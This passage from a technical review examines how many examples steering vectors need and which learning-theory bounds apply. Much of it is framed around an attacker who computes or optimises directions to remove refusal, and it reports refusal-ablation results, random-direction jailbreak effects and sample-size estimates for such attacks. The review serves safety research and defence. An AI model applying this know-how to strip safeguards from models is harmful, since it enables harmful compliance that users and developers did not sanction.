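| 2 | −8.9% | −31.6% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Most of the improvement came within the first five examples, long before the steering effect levelled off. A vector from one or two examples contains a lot unrelated to the target behaviour, and averaging quickly removes much of it. The larger model lost more at every sample size. This seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that larger models resist this kind of damage better, but that conclusion is based on a different measure, the coherence of steered text.

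In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), the number of examples needed was of the same order of magnitude. The paper uses steering to repair reasoning models that often fail to finish an answer after pruning (deleting some of their weights). In one 7-billion-parameter model, steering raised the share of finished answers on a coding test from 34.2% to between 52.9% and 57.6%. Finding the direction with 50 samples per class worked about as well as using 100 or the full set.

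Joad and colleagues compared refusal vectors computed from 32 refused prompts with vectors computed from up to 128. Refusal rates in the steered Gemma model changed by at most four percentage points. Two limitations weaken this as evidence that 32 prompts are enough. Only four of the eleven categories had 128 prompts, and for hate speech the larger set had just 47. The test also used a steering strength at which the model refused nearly everything, so even a clearly better vector could have raised the refusal rate only slightly.

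### Larger samples allow stronger steering

The number of examples needed depends partly on how strongly someone wants to steer the model. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate talk to deception, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. They found that vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths. With more data, the behaviour kept intensifying as they raised the strength, and the text quality collapsed at a higher strength. They concluded that about ten examples capture the direction and that 100 or more make stronger steering usable.

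The ten-example figure is tentative. Bas and Novak did not report how closely a vector from ten examples matched one from the full dataset, and their published curve shows only one persona, a vegan. The full set of 200 examples for each behaviour combined ten prompts with 20 questions, so the examples were not independent and may hold less information than 200 separate prompts would.

The raw difference between the two averages also shrank as the dataset grew, even though steering improved. This is probably because the noise in a small sample has not averaged out, which makes the vector longer. Multiplying that vector by the same coefficient then gives a larger push, much of it in irrelevant directions.

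*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a test suite for steering methods, defines sample efficiency as the share of the full-data improvement that a smaller sample recovers. It compares 6, 12, 36 and 72 labelled examples per concept with a full set of 144. To keep the comparison simple, it uses the strength chosen for the full set for every vector. But if small-sample vectors work best at lower strengths, as Bas and Novak found, this method will understate how useful small samples are to someone who can adjust the strength.

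### Behaviours that barely respond

For some behaviours, no practical number of examples seems to be enough. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, an early large test of steering, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on 40 datasets, most with 1,000 questions each. They used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, but many behaviours hardly responded on average. In several datasets, steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the test questions.

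Too little data probably doesn't explain most of these failures. Four hundred questions is well past the point where most of Braun's vectors settled, and Braun used the same Llama model, the same layer and datasets from the same collection. Tan and colleagues list small or poor datasets as one possible cause, but they also suggest that a model may not represent some behaviours along a single direction, or may represent what researchers call one behaviour as several.

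Part of the variation came from details of the question format. The target answer was A as often as B in the training sets, yet steering often worked much better for one letter than the other. The favoured letter differed between datasets. Adding more questions in the same format would not fix this problem.

Tan and colleagues also found that behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steerability in their tests therefore depended more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

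Bas and Novak also found large differences between behaviours, though they used 200 examples for each. On their 100-point scale, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and 71.3 for harmful tendencies such as deception, slightly above what they got by instructing the same model to behave that way. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and instructions scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but cannot supply the biographical knowledge an imitation needs.

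### Prompts unlike the training prompts

All the counts so far come from tests on prompts similar to those used to build the vector. To test less similar prompts, Hao and colleagues wrote 540 new questions with the help of another model. Half asked for a choice between two options, and half were open-ended questions of the kind a user might ask. Llama 3 70B scored each steered reply for the target behaviour and for coherence. Neither the many-example vectors nor the single-pair vectors had a clear effect. Hao and colleagues warn that they did not check the scores against human judgement and that the questions didn't come from real users.

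Tan and colleagues had found better transfer, but to prompts closer to the training prompts. They kept the multiple-choice questions and added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer without the instruction tended to stay easy with it, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, although the average effect was smaller. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings, which is a limitation when the goal is to push a model towards something it rarely does.

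One cause of such failures is that a direction can pick up anything that accompanies the concept in the training data. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*. In their refusal experiments, 95% of the harmful training prompts used disguises such as role-play or hypothetical scenarios, and 95% of the harmless ones were direct requests. They computed a difference in means from this mixture and tested it on the same mixture and on the reverse, where most harmful prompts were direct and most harmless ones were disguised.

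Control is measured after steering by dividing the likelihood of a reply opening that suits the prompt by the likelihood of one that does the opposite. A score below 1 means that the steered model is more likely to produce the opposite opening, so lower scores mean stronger control.

| Difference in means, refusal | Accuracy as a classifier | Control score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, same mixture | 94.7% | 0.007 |
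| Gemma 2B, reversed mixture | 44.0% | 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (layer 15), same mixture | 94.0% | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (layer 15), reversed mixture | 22.7% | 2.20 |

Both directions did worse than guessing at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones in the reversed mixture. Steering with these directions also failed in Qwen but remained very effective in Gemma. More prompts would not have fixed the classification problem, because a larger sample of the original mixture would contain the same link between harm and disguise.

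Karlekar and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a method that learns one direction shared by all kinds of prompt, plus a correction for each known kind. On the reversed mixture, the shared direction classified 81.5% of prompts correctly in Gemma, but only 51.5% in Qwen at layer 15. Across 30 tests covering refusal, toxicity and grammar, a version of the method was the most accurate classifier in 28 and gave the strongest control in 19. The plain difference in means gave the strongest control in the other 11.

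They also tried the Gemma directions on 400 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset they had not used for training. The difference in means classified 65% of the prompts correctly and the shared direction 80%, while a direction from Arditi and colleagues' method did no better than chance. All three had control scores between 0.010 and 0.018, so for refusal in this model, control transferred to a new dataset much better than classification did. The control scores cover only the openings of standard replies, so they are weaker evidence about complete answers.

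Joad and colleagues found that the choice of prompts also matters for removing refusal. Directions from single categories, each based on 32 refused prompts, eliminated between 0% and 74% of refusals on a shared test set, depending on the category and the model. A direction based on a few dozen refused prompts from a mixture of all eleven categories eliminated between 70% and 87%. Samples of similar size can therefore give very different results. The mixture included every category in the test, so this is not evidence of transfer to new kinds of request.

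### The measured counts

The first three rows below concern the stability of the vector, and the rest concern the model's behaviour.

| Study | Model | Outcome | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Cosine similarity above 0.9 with a 500-pair reference, for most behaviours | 100 pairs |
| Braun | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Cosine similarity above 0.95 with the same reference, for most behaviours | 150 pairs |
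| Joad and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Average cosine similarity of 0.96 with a reference from 19,920 prompts | 32 refused and 32 answered prompts |
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | Wedding-related words in over 90% of completions | 1 pair |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | No average loss on MMLU | 5 examples |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Little further gain in steering | About 80 to 100 examples |
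| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | Steering works at low strengths | About 10 examples |
| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | Stronger steering becomes usable | 100 or more examples |
| *To Reason but Not to Stop* | Two pruned 7B reasoning models | About the same effect as with larger samples | 50 samples per class |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Refusal rates within 4 points of those with up to 128 refused prompts | 32 refused and 32 answered prompts |
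| Tan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | Many behaviours still barely respond | 400 questions for most datasets |

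## Which theory predicts how many examples are needed?

The measured example counts are far below what the common VC bound requires, but elementary statistics gives numbers of about the right size. The error of a difference in means, like that of any average, depends on how much the data vary and how many examples are used. Computing the difference doesn't involve searching a hypothesis class, so the formula for its error has no capacity term.

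### The error of an average

Let δ be the true difference in means, the vector that an attacker would get from unlimited prompts of both kinds. With n prompts per class, the attacker gets v = δ + e instead, where e is sampling noise. Averaging n independent activations divides the variance of every coordinate by n. Adding up the coordinates for both classes gives

average of ‖v − δ‖² = (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋) / n

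where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and each trace is a class's total variance. This holds for any distribution with finite variances, as long as the prompts are independent. D matters only if it changes the traces. For matched pairs, the total variance of the differences replaces the sum of the two traces.

The noise matters in proportion to the length of δ. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two:

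SNR = ‖δ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

The average squared error is therefore ‖δ‖² / (n · SNR). If e is perpendicular to δ, the two vectors are the short sides of a right triangle and v is the long side. The cosine of the angle between v and the true direction is then

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(n · SNR))

This approximation is accurate only when the noise is nearly perpendicular to δ and close to its average length. Both are likely when the noise is spread over many directions and δ is not one of the directions with the most variance. If all 4,096 directions have equal variance, only 1/4,096 of the noise's squared length lies along δ on average. With an effective dimension of 16, the formula is only a rough guide, because the squared length of normally distributed noise typically varies by 35% around its average and the noise can point noticeably towards or away from δ.

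### Calibrating the formula on one measurement

One measured cosine is enough to estimate the SNR. In Gemma 2 9B, refusal directions computed from 32 prompts per class had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with a direction computed from almost 20,000 prompts. Solving the formula for n · SNR gives 0.96²/(1 − 0.96²), or about 11.8, and dividing by 32 gives an SNR of about 0.37. The formula then predicts cosines of 0.52 with one prompt per class, 0.86 with eight and 0.99 with 128.

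Another result in the same paper provides a partial check. Two vectors from separate samples each contain their own noise, so their cosine with each other should be 0.92, the square of their cosine with the true direction. When Joad and colleagues used a single random sample of 32 prompts per class as the reference, other samples had an average cosine of 0.90 with it. This is close to the prediction, but the average depends on which reference sample they drew.

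A similar calculation for Llama-2-7B-Chat gives a much lower SNR. For most behaviours, Braun found cosines above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Corrected for the overlap between the samples and the reference, these thresholds imply SNRs of about 0.03 and 0.04, which roughly agree, as they should if the formula is right. The question format is one likely reason they are so low. The two examples in each pair have different answer letters, and the letter that stands for the behaviour changes from question to question, which adds variation unrelated to the behaviour.

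The next table shows the predictions for both SNRs, along with the bound on Rademacher complexity from Teo and colleagues, L√(D/N), for L = 1 and D = 4,096. N is the total number of prompts, 2n.

| Prompts per class (or pairs) | Predicted cosine, SNR 0.37 | Predicted cosine, SNR 0.03 | Limit on complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 45 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 16 |
| 32 | 0.96 (used to set the SNR) | 0.70 | 8 |
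| 128 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 4 |

With 32 prompts per class, or 64 in total, the complexity limit is √(4,096/64) = 8. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound that adds 8 to the training error is vacuous. The error formula does give a usable prediction for the same prompts.

These cosines may also explain why vectors computed from very few prompts can work. At a cosine of 0.52, the part of the vector along the true direction is about half as long as the whole vector. A larger α can make up for that, but it also increases the push in irrelevant directions.

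The calibration only illustrates the formula, because a single measurement is enough to set the SNR but not to test the prediction. The 0.37 also applies to just one layer, one model and one set of prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that refusal directions from resampled prompts stayed above a cosine of 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some early and middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B. A proper test would calculate the SNR from the means and variances of the activations, use it to predict the cosine at several sample sizes, and compare those predictions with cosines measured against a reference direction from separate prompts. It would also need to correct the SNR, which is too high by about 1/n when computed from a sample because the squared length of v includes noise.

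### The capacity bound contains the noise but not the signal

Despite these different results, the two formulas are closely related. Suppose someone shuffles the labels on 64 prompts and computes the difference in means between two random groups of 32. The result is 2/N times the sum of the activations with random plus and minus signs. The Rademacher complexity of linear functions with L = 1 is 1/N times the average length of such a sum, which is about half the length of a steering vector computed from shuffled labels.

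If the activations within each class are standard normal in 4,096 dimensions, the noise in a difference in means from 32 prompts per class has a length of about 16, twice the limit of 8. The capacity bound accounts for this noise but not for the length of δ, and the same noise changes the direction less when δ is longer. An SNR of 0.37 makes δ about 55 long, and adding perpendicular noise of length 16 gives the cosine of 0.96.

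### SNR and steerability in six models

A vector with a high SNR should be possible to estimate from few examples. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) investigated whether SNR also predicts how well the vector steers. They used six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families. Their 38 multiple-choice datasets covered 26 personality traits and attitudes, five kinds of truthfulness and seven areas of safety.

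They computed a difference in means from half of each dataset, at each layer, and steered the model on the other half. Steerability was the slope of the line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the target answer. They compared it with four statistics, all computed from the first half:

- SNR, as defined above.
- Mean alignment, the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each pair.
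- Manifold capacity, which measures how few dimensions are enough to keep the two sets of activations apart.
- Intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the pair differences occupy, based on distances between neighbouring points.

The second column of the table gives the range of correlations across the six models, with each dataset at each layer as one observation. The next two columns give the correlations with the models pooled and average differences between datasets or between layers removed.

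| Statistic | Correlation with steerability | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor, but its lead over mean alignment is small. When they correlated ranks instead of values, mean alignment was slightly ahead in all six models. The two statistics are closely related because the difference within a single pair is a steering vector with n = 1, so mean alignment is roughly the cosine that the formula above predicts for one pair.

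Intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions that the differences occupy, was a poor predictor of how well a vector steers. Its correlation with steerability was negative for the personality datasets and positive for truthfulness and safety, and it nearly vanished after controlling for layer. These comparisons are between datasets and layers within models, so they don't test whether models with a larger D are easier to steer.

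Part of the correlation with SNR may come from how the study measures steerability. The study multiplies the raw steering vector by the strength, so a longer vector changes the activations more at the same strength, and the SNR also rises with the vector's length. Length can't explain the whole correlation, because mean alignment doesn't depend directly on it and predicts steerability almost as well.

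To find out why separation predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known true direction plus a random selection of other directions. Across 6,000 runs, they varied the number of coordinates (from 512 to 5,120), the number of active directions, the overlap between directions and the gap between the two classes. They then measured how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. The rank correlation with this match was 0.91 for SNR, 0.90 for mean alignment, 0.43 for manifold capacity and −0.42 for intrinsic dimension. SNR was only weakly related to the number of active directions (−0.33) and unrelated to their overlap.

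The formula for the cosine predicts this result, because every run used 400 pairs and, with n fixed, the cosine rises whenever the SNR does. The experiment therefore confirms the statistics in a setting where a true direction exists by design, but it can't establish that real models have one.

The authors note that they tested only differences in means, used only multiple-choice questions, and didn't check whether steering made free text less fluent. They also note that their results are correlations, so a third property of the activations could cause both the separation and the steerability.

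### A capacity measure that depends on the data

Manifold capacity is related to Cover's capacity but replaces individual points with whole sets of activations. To compute it, we represent each class by the convex hull of its activations and project both hulls at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions in which a hyperplane can still separate the hulls with high probability, and the manifold capacity is 2/N_crit.

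Two single points almost always stay apart when projected onto a line, so N_crit is 1 and the capacity is 2. That matches Cover's figure of two points per adjustable weight. If two broad clouds need 40 dimensions, their capacity is 0.05.

A high VC dimension weakens the guarantee for new examples, but a high manifold capacity means the two actual classes are easy to separate. Manifold capacity depends on the real labels and the shape of the data, and two models with the same D can have very different manifold capacities.

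This is closer to what Teo and colleagues need for their argument. If harmful and harmless prompts had a higher manifold capacity in wider models, that would support their claim about linear separation. N_crit also indicates how far someone could randomly compress the activations before the two classes began to overlap.

Manifold capacity nevertheless predicted steerability less well than SNR in all six models. A likely reason is that a convex hull depends on the outermost examples, while a difference in means depends on the averages. A few unusual prompts can make two hulls overlap without moving either average much.

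### Learning a new category from a few examples

Neuroscientists have a more complete theory of learning from class averages. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) studied how people and animals might learn a new visual category from one to five examples. Their learner averages the examples of each category and assigns a new image to the category with the nearer average, which is the classifier that a difference in means defines.

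For m examples per class, they predict the error on class a as the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

S = ½ × (signal + bias/m) / √( 1/(km) + overlap_b/m + overlap_a )

The terms are:

- The signal is the squared distance between the class centres, divided by the total variance of class a.
- The bias is the total variance of class b divided by that of class a, minus 1. A class that varies more than the other is more likely to have its examples misclassified.
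- k is the effective dimension of class a.
- The two overlaps measure how much each class varies along the line between the centres.

More training examples shrink every term that contains m. The last overlap doesn't shrink, because new examples vary along that line no matter how accurately the learner estimates the averages.

In this formula, a larger effective dimension lowers the predicted error. Suppose there is no overlap and the signal is 0.1, which corresponds to an SNR of 0.05 if both classes vary equally. With five examples per class, the predicted error is 33% for an effective dimension of 16, 19% for 64 and 4% for 256. The error falls because the noise in a new example and the noise in the averages are unlikely to point the same way when there are many possible directions. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* uses a fuller version of the formula,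 with an extra term that raises the error when the classes vary in the same directions.

This gives some support to the intuition that more dimensions make a concept easier to find. But the formula depends on the effective dimension within each class, which can stay the same when D grows. It also holds the signal fixed, though a model with a higher effective dimension might have a weaker one.

When a learner sees only M of the available coordinates, or M random combinations of them, the same theory predicts that S is divided by √(1 + k/M), where k is the effective dimension of the full activations. In an image-recognition network with 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, k was about 35, and a learner with access to about 200 units did almost as well as one with access to all of them. With the same k, compressing 4,096 coordinates to 896 would lower S by less than 2%, and compressing them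 to 64 would lower it by about 19%. So compression makes a concept harder to learn, as Teo and colleagues expected, but the effect is small until the number of dimensions approaches k. These figures are for compressing a single network and don't predict the difference between two separately trained models.

The experiments also separate the effect of training from that of width. Sorscher and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 kinds of image and tested it on pairs drawn from 1,000 new kinds. Accuracy averaged 92.0% with one example of each and 98.6% with five. With five examples, an untrained copy of the network reached only 56%, where guessing would give 50%. A learner using the raw images, which have more than 150,000 coordinates, reached 66%. The trained and untrained networks have the same number of coordinates, so linear classifiers have the same VC dimension on both. The review *Representations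 and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* attributes this kind of rapid learning to what a network has already learned from many other categories.

An attacker who needs only a few dozen prompts probably benefits from the same thing, because a model's training has already separated the requests it refuses from those it answers. But the theory covers only classification, not steering, and was tested on images and on recordings from monkeys' brains.

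### Why one study found no link

In November 2025, Bas and Novak reported that separation did not predict steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (correlation −0.045). With 50 data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so their measure of separation is very unlikely to have a correlation as high as the 0.69 that Bhattarai and Alhanai found in the same model.

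However, Bas and Novak describe that measure in one place as the average difference in activations between positive and negative examples, and in another as the difference in how strongly those examples express the trait. Neither version divides by the spread within each class, as the SNR does. Bhattarai and Alhanai used their personality datasets to test what this division adds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the squared distance between the averages had a correlation of −0.03 with steerability, while the full SNR had a correlation of 0.70. The distance had a higher rank correlation, at 0.49, and in the Qwen and Gemma models it had correlations of 0.60 to 0.72. In the smaller Qwen model, its correlation was higher than the SNR's.

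The studies also measured success differently. Bas and Novak scored free-text answers and compared behaviours at a single layer. They used the final score as their outcome, so a behaviour the model already showed without steering could score well even if steering added little. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how much steering changed the model's preference between two fixed answers, and included many layers.

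Braun's study also examined different behaviours at one layer. It measured class separation with the discriminability index, d′, which is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical spread along the line through them. Across 36 multiple-choice datasets, behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer. The choice of a single layer is therefore unlikely to explain the null result, and the main remaining candidates are the separation measure and the free-text scoring.

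In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether d′ could identify the layers where steering works best on free text, with five behaviours in three models. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. On free text, the median depended on which activations they used to compute the vector. It was 89% when they averaged over all the tokens in a response, 80% with the last token before the response, and 33% with the last token of the response.

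Predicting the success of individual answers was harder. On multiple-choice questions, the position of an answer's activation along the steering direction predicted almost perfectly whether the answer matched the behaviour, but only for the three behaviours with a high d′. On free text, Hundia and colleagues found no consistent relationship. Their results show that separation remains informative about layers when a model writes freely, but not that it can rank 50 different behaviours, as Bas and Novak tried to do.

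SNR and d′ are also not interchangeable, because d′ ignores spread in every direction except the steering direction. Suppose two classes are 10 units apart and have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 directions. Then d′ is 10, and a classifier that knew the true direction would almost never make a mistake. But the SNR is only 100/8,192, or 0.012, and the formula predicts that an attacker would need about 350 prompts per class for a cosine of 0.9. With 896 directions and the same distance between the classes, the attacker would need only 76. A concept can therefore be almost perfectly separable and still take many examples to locate, and dimensions that add only noise increase the number needed.

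## Do any learning bounds cover an adversary who searches?

The formula for the error of an average applies to an attacker who computes one steering vector and uses it. Other attackers search, either by trying several vectors and keeping the best or by adjusting one until the model's behaviour changes. Learning theory has a simple, useful bound for an attacker who picks from a list, but offers much less for one who optimises. The bounds in the branch explicitly about adversaries concern the number of the defender's examples, not the attacker's.

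### What each attacker learns

| How the attacker gets a vector | What the attacker learns | From what sample |
|---|---|---|
| Averages activations | The difference between two means | Activations from two sets of prompts |
| Keeps the best of several candidates | Which candidate changes behaviour most often | Steered responses to validation prompts |
| Optimises a vector against a fixed model | A vector that changes the responses to certain prompts | Those prompts, possibly only one |

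Researchers often combine averaging with selection. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, computed several candidate refusal directions as differences in means, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on a validation set. The finite-list bound concerns only the validation prompts, not the prompts used to compute the means.

### Choosing from a finite list

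Suppose an attacker fixes K candidates before looking at m independent validation prompts. Each steered response counts as 1 if the behaviour changed as intended and 0 otherwise. A candidate's true success rate is the probability that it works on a new prompt from the same source, and its observed rate is the share of validation prompts on which it works.

For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, gives

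probability that the two rates differ by more than t ≤ 2e^(−2mt²)

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that any of the K candidates is off by more than t is at most 2K·e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2m) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate is within t of the true rate for every candidate, including the one the attacker picks after seeing the results.

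With 160 candidates, 32 validation prompts and 95% confidence, ln(2 × 160/0.05) = ln 6,400, or about 8.76. Dividing by 64 gives 0.137, and the square root is 0.37. If the best candidate works on 30 of the 32 prompts, or 94%, it should work on at least 57% of new ones.

The guarantee is loose but not vacuous, and most of the looseness comes from the small number of prompts. With 32 prompts, t is 0.24 for a single candidate and 0.37 for 160. Doubling the list to 320 raises t only to 0.38, and a list of a million raises it to 0.52. Getting t down to 0.1 with 160 candidates takes 439 prompts.

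The bound is tighter when the winning candidate has no failures on the validation set. A candidate that fails on a share ε of all prompts passes m independent tests with probability (1 − ε)^m. With the same K = 160 candidates and m = 32 prompts, setting K(1 − ε)^m equal to 0.05 gives an ε of about 0.22, so the winner should fail on at most about 22% of new prompts.

The hidden dimension doesn't appear in the bound because the proof uses only each candidate's successes and failures. A vector with 896 coordinates and one with 4,096 both produce a row of 32 zeros and ones. A model with more layers might give the attacker more candidates, but the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

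This bound covers changes in behaviour rather than labels, unlike the bounds for linear classifiers. Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost surely differ from any that a prompt produces. The bound still applies, because its random examples are prompts and the attacker scores each one after steering.

The guarantee fails if the attacker uses the validation results to design more candidates, because the list is then no longer fixed in advance. It also fails if new prompts come from a different source. Even when it holds, it doesn't ensure that the list contains anything useful. If all 160 candidates are poor, the bound only ensures that the attacker probably won't mistake one of them for an excellent one.

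### Optimising against a fixed model

An attacker who optimises raises two separate questions. One is whether any vector within some length limit makes this model answer a given prompt it would otherwise refuse. That is a fact about the model and involves no distribution over prompts or generalisation gap, so a capacity bound can't rule such a vector out.

The other question is whether the vector also works on new prompts. This is a matter of generalisation, because the attacker chose the vector using a sample of prompts.

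The finite-list bound can be stretched to cover this case. A computer stores each coordinate with limited precision, and with 16 bits per coordinate there are at most 2^(16D) possible vectors. Putting that number in place of K gives

t = √( (16D · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

This bound does depend on D. For a t of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the attacker would need about 500,000 prompts when D is 896 and 2.3 million when D is 4,096. As with the VC bound, the attacker gets a weaker guarantee on the wider model. The numbers are so large because the bound has to hold simultaneously for every vector that the computer can store.

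A fresh test needs far fewer prompts. If the attacker finishes optimising and then tries the final vector once on 32 new prompts, K is 1 and t is 0.24, however long the search took and however large D is. But because this test happens after the search, its guarantee doesn't predict how many prompts the optimisation will need to find a vector that transfers.

### Random directions and the refusal direction

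Directions that weaken safety don't seem to be rare. *The Rogue Scalpel* (ICLR 2026) reports that steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Random directions aren't learned from examples, so sample size can't explain this result.

It also poses a problem for explanations that rest on one refusal direction. Let r̂ be that direction and u a random direction, both vectors of length one in D dimensions. The squared coordinates of u add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/D for any choice of perpendicular axes. We can choose r̂ as one of the axes, so the squared overlap (u · r̂)² also averages 1/D, and the typical overlap is 1/√D. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

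In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random push has to be about 64 times as long as a push straight along the refusal direction to move an activation equally far along it. Half of all random pushes move the activation towards more refusal. If steering affected refusal only through this one direction, random steering of a fixed length should get weaker as models get wider, because the typical overlap with the direction falls from 0.033 at 896 dimensions to 0.016 at 4,096.

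Assuming a few more refusal directions doesn't do much to explain how random pushes affect refusal. If k perpendicular directions matter, the share of a random direction's length that lies in the space they span is typically √(k/D), which is 0.05 for ten directions and 0.16 for a hundred. Alternatively, later layers may turn part of a random push into a push against refusal, or a long enough push may disrupt the model more generally.

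For vectors that people build on purpose, overlap with the refusal direction does predict a lot. Li and colleagues steered six chat models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards traits that are not explicitly about refusal, such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They measured how often the steered models gave unsafe answers to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, with and without simple jailbreak wording. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the rate of unsafe answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

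The rate tended to rise when a vector pointed against the refusal direction and fall when it pointed along it. For one type of jailbreak, cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variance in this side effect in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. The reported correlation and p-value for Qwen 3B imply a sample of only about nine vectors, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

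The overlap predicts the side effect, but this doesn't show that the overlap causes it. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector before steering, the average side effect shrank by only 11% to 25%. They suggest that safety may depend on several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the removed component. In either case, the overlap would predict the side effect partly because it correlates with other factors.

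The fitted line also gives a rough estimate of the effect of a random overlap. In Qwen 7B, where D is 3,584, an overlap of 0.017 corresponds to about two percentage points per unit of steering strength. If the refusal component accounts for only a fifth of that, as the removal experiment suggests, the effect is about 0.4 points per unit. The comparison is loose because the regression used jailbreak prompts and vectors of a particular length, but it doesn't suggest that a single direction is sufficient.

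Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, optimised a direction so that removing it from a steering vector would restore refusals of harmful requests, keep the vector's intended effect and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average jailbreak success rate.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
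| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

In Qwen 7B, removing the standard refusal direction barely lowered the rate, while removing the learned one lowered it to well below the unsteered model's rate. Li and Kasneci take this as evidence that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. They may be right, but a rate below the unsteered model's suggests that the edited vector promotes refusal. Subtracting a learned direction can have this effect because it changes the vector's overlap with every direction that isn't perpendicular to the learned one.

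They trained on plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and report that the benefit carried over to three other kinds. So an optimised direction with thousands of coordinates can transfer, at least when a defender optimises it.

### Learning a classifier that resists an adversary

A large body of learning theory deals with adversaries. In it, a defender trains a classifier on N examples, and an adversary may then replace each new input x with any member of a set U(x) of permitted alterations. The classifier's robust error is the probability that a new example has at least one permitted alteration that the classifier gets wrong.

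For steering, x could be an activation, and U(x) could contain every activation within a distance s of it. The definition assumes that the adversary finds the worst alteration without learning anything, so the sample sizes in the theorems count only the defender's examples.

*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018) defines an adversarial VC dimension, which measures the capacity of a class of classifiers after an adversary has corrupted the inputs. For linear classifiers, it equals the ordinary VC dimension when the size of the alterations is limited. For other classes, it can be larger or smaller.

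Awasthi and colleagues, whose bound on ordinary Rademacher complexity supplied Theorem 1 of the capacity argument, also worked out the adversarial version. An alteration of length s can lower the score y(w · x) by at most s times the length of w. In the coin-toss average that defines Rademacher complexity, this adds a term equal to −s‖w‖ times the average coin. The term can help a function match the coins only when their sum is negative, which happens at most half the time. The size of the sum averages at most √N, so the adversary adds at most

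sL / (2√N)

to the complexity limit. There is no D in this term. With 256 examples, L = 1 and alterations of length 10, it comes to 0.31, compared with a limit of 4 for standard normal activations in 4,096 dimensions.

The bound depends on D again if the adversary may change every coordinate by up to s, as is common in work on images. The extra term is then √D times as large. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) shows that some such growth with dimension is unavoidable unless the defender limits the sum of the absolute weights. In its experiments, the adversarial generalisation gap also grew with the number of features. This growth does not by itself show that wide models are more vulnerable, because changing each of D coordinates by s amounts to a push of length s√D, so the adversary also gets stronger as D grows. People usually measure a steering push by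 its total length, and the term without D is the right one for that measure.

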